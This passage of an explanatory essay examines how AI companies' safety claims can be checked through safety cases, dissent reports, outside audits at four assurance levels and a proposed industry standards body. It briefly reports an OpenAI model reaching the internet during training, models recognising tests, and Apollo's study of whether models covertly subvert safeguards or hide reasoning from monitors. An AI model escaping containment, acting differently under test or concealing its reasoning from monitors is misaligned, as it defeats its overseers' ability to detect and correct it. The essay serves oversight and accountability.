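OpenAI adopted much of this idea on 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models had reached the internet during training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". The company conceded that matching the rigor of safety cases for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each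 new level of capability brings new complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and not to the use of finished models. Under the guidelines, a company should give evidence on how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. For example, developers should store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them later, and should limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training has to stop. By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had already introduced.

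### When a persuasive document hides weak evidence

A weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the crash, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe.

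AI companies could easily make the same mistake, because a model's predecessors usually won't have caused a catastrophe either. A long document with diagrams and hundreds of references may also discourage a busy executive from asking whether the central test measured the right thing.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by 卜, describes a sensible precaution in OpenAI's guidelines. After a team finishes its safety case, another employee looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then read the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if a new problem might invalidate it.

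Because one veto is enough to stop a run, a run is easier to stop than to approve. But the dissenter and the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and the reviewers may have spent months planning the run. Publishing the dissent reports, with dangerous details removed, would let outsiders judge how hard the dissenters had looked for problems. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts whether the guidelines would be enough, but thinks they would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of present practice if it fully carried them out.

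Outsiders have begun to test some of the claims themselves. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess these claims:

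- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use is the easiest to refute, because a single record of an attempt would be enough. The claim about strong tests depends on the tests' strength, so Apollo would need to state the testing effort as precisely as in the rewritten claim about Model X. The claim about detection is the hardest to check, because Apollo can't count cases that every monitor missed. But it could train a model to conceal its reasoning and measure how often the monitors catch it.

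### Four levels of audit

Even if a company writes a precise claim and a careful safety case, the public may still have to take its word for the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which outside auditors check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover the whole company, including how it uses its models internally and protects their weights.

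The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At higher levels, auditors have more access and rely on fewer assumptions. Depending on the level and scope, they might need to examine a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power and minutes of decisions, and to interview staff privately.

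Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best existing practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine a broader range of its risks. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic, which began nine months later, seems closer to AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An AAL-4 audit would let the auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

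For Model X, an auditor at a low level might run the 300 trials on a version the company supplied and take the company's word that customers get the same version. With more access, the auditor could check that claim against the server records and ask engineers about exemptions. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to verify that the records were genuine and complete.

That last step is very difficult because a dishonest company controls both the product and the records. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI company could give auditors a version of a model with stronger safeguards than the one it runs, or leave a training run out of its records. Auditors would need reliable ways to confirm that the model they tested is the one on the company's servers, and to account for all the company's computing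 power. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make such audits practical.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. They are also among the few people who know what assessors currently can't see, and their low rating of current practice includes their own employers' work.

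### Secrets, and who pays

Companies reasonably object that they can't publish everything, such as the questions that expose weaknesses in a biological filter.

Very little of the claim about Model X needs to be secret, though. The laboratory could publish the number of trials, the testers' qualifications, the hours they spent and the results without revealing the questions. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions beforehand, which is a short code calculated from the file that would change if even one word were changed. An authorised inspector could later use the code to confirm that nobody had replaced the hard questions with easy ones.

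For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors read it at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

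Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from looking for failures, since a tester who tries to get round a filter may break the company's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours to protect people who do this research in good faith and follow good practice.

Auditors who depend on a company's fees have much the same conflict of interest as Accenture has at Anthropic. The paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

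These rules would reduce the problem, but each company would still hire and pay its own auditor. Companies could instead pay into a common fund that chose the auditor for each of them. An auditor who upset one company would then have less to lose, as long as the companies did not control the fund.

### A standards body for the industry

Companies would be easier to compare if they all had to support their claims in the same way. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. OpenAI has argued that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" (quoted in Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*).

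On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. The new body would use benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier, and companies would submit those models up to 30 days before release. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

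Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reports that the industry would pay for the body, which could also coordinate a slowdown in development. Completing the 300 trials of Model X within thirty days would require about 75 testers working at once.

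By September the companies' plan had become weaker in an important respect: The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported that the three companies were going ahead with a standards body without government oversight. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hoped to launch it, as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

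SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (in Chinese) that it would also define what companies must do to meet their existing voluntary commitments. A shared definition would make it harder for a company to reinterpret its promise after seeing the results.

The comparison with FINRA is weak on enforcement. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency approves its rules. No such agency would oversee SAFA, and the reports do not mention any power to punish members. Meta would probably not take part in the first round of assessments. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to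 ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

The founders had also not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or leave that to others, such as the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, was on the list of possible scientific advisers, though 李 says the companies had not yet approached everyone on it. If she took the job while still running METR, she would advise a body that certifies organisations like hers.

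Critics worry that SAFA could shut out competitors, particularly developers who publish their models' weights. Hassabis's proposal would reduce that risk by exempting smaller developers and universities whose models fall below the frontier, but large companies could still write rules that suit their own products.

A standard can also be proposed before there is a reliable way to measure it. At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την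 υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek-language report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI published scores for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

If regulators adopted such a measure now, companies might spend years meeting thresholds that had little to do with danger. But companies can agree on how to report their evidence before the science is finished. A rule requiring every company to state which version it tested, how many trials it ran and how much effort the attackers made would remain useful even if researchers replaced every test. Regulators can set thresholds later, with a date for reviewing them.

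### A checklist for readers

A company can answer these questions without giving away secrets. Anthropic answered none of them when it claimed to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry." It did much better with its 2025 planning trial for Opus 4, where it named the model and gave the participants' time, their scores and the limit it used, though the trial was too small to settle the matter.

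1. Which model, version and products does the claim cover, and do the safeguards protect all of them all the time?
2. Which harmful requests did the testers try, and how much skill, time and equipment did they have?
3. What number does the company give for "reliable" or "low", and does it apply to each request or to each attacker?
4. How many independent trials did the testers run, and did the company report them all? If there were no failures, divide 3 by the number of trials.
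5. Who wrote the test, marked it and paid for it, and could the company have stopped publication?
6. Which doubts does the company admit it has not resolved?
7. When does the claim expire, and what would end it sooner?
8. What will the company do if the claim proves false, and can anyone make it do so?
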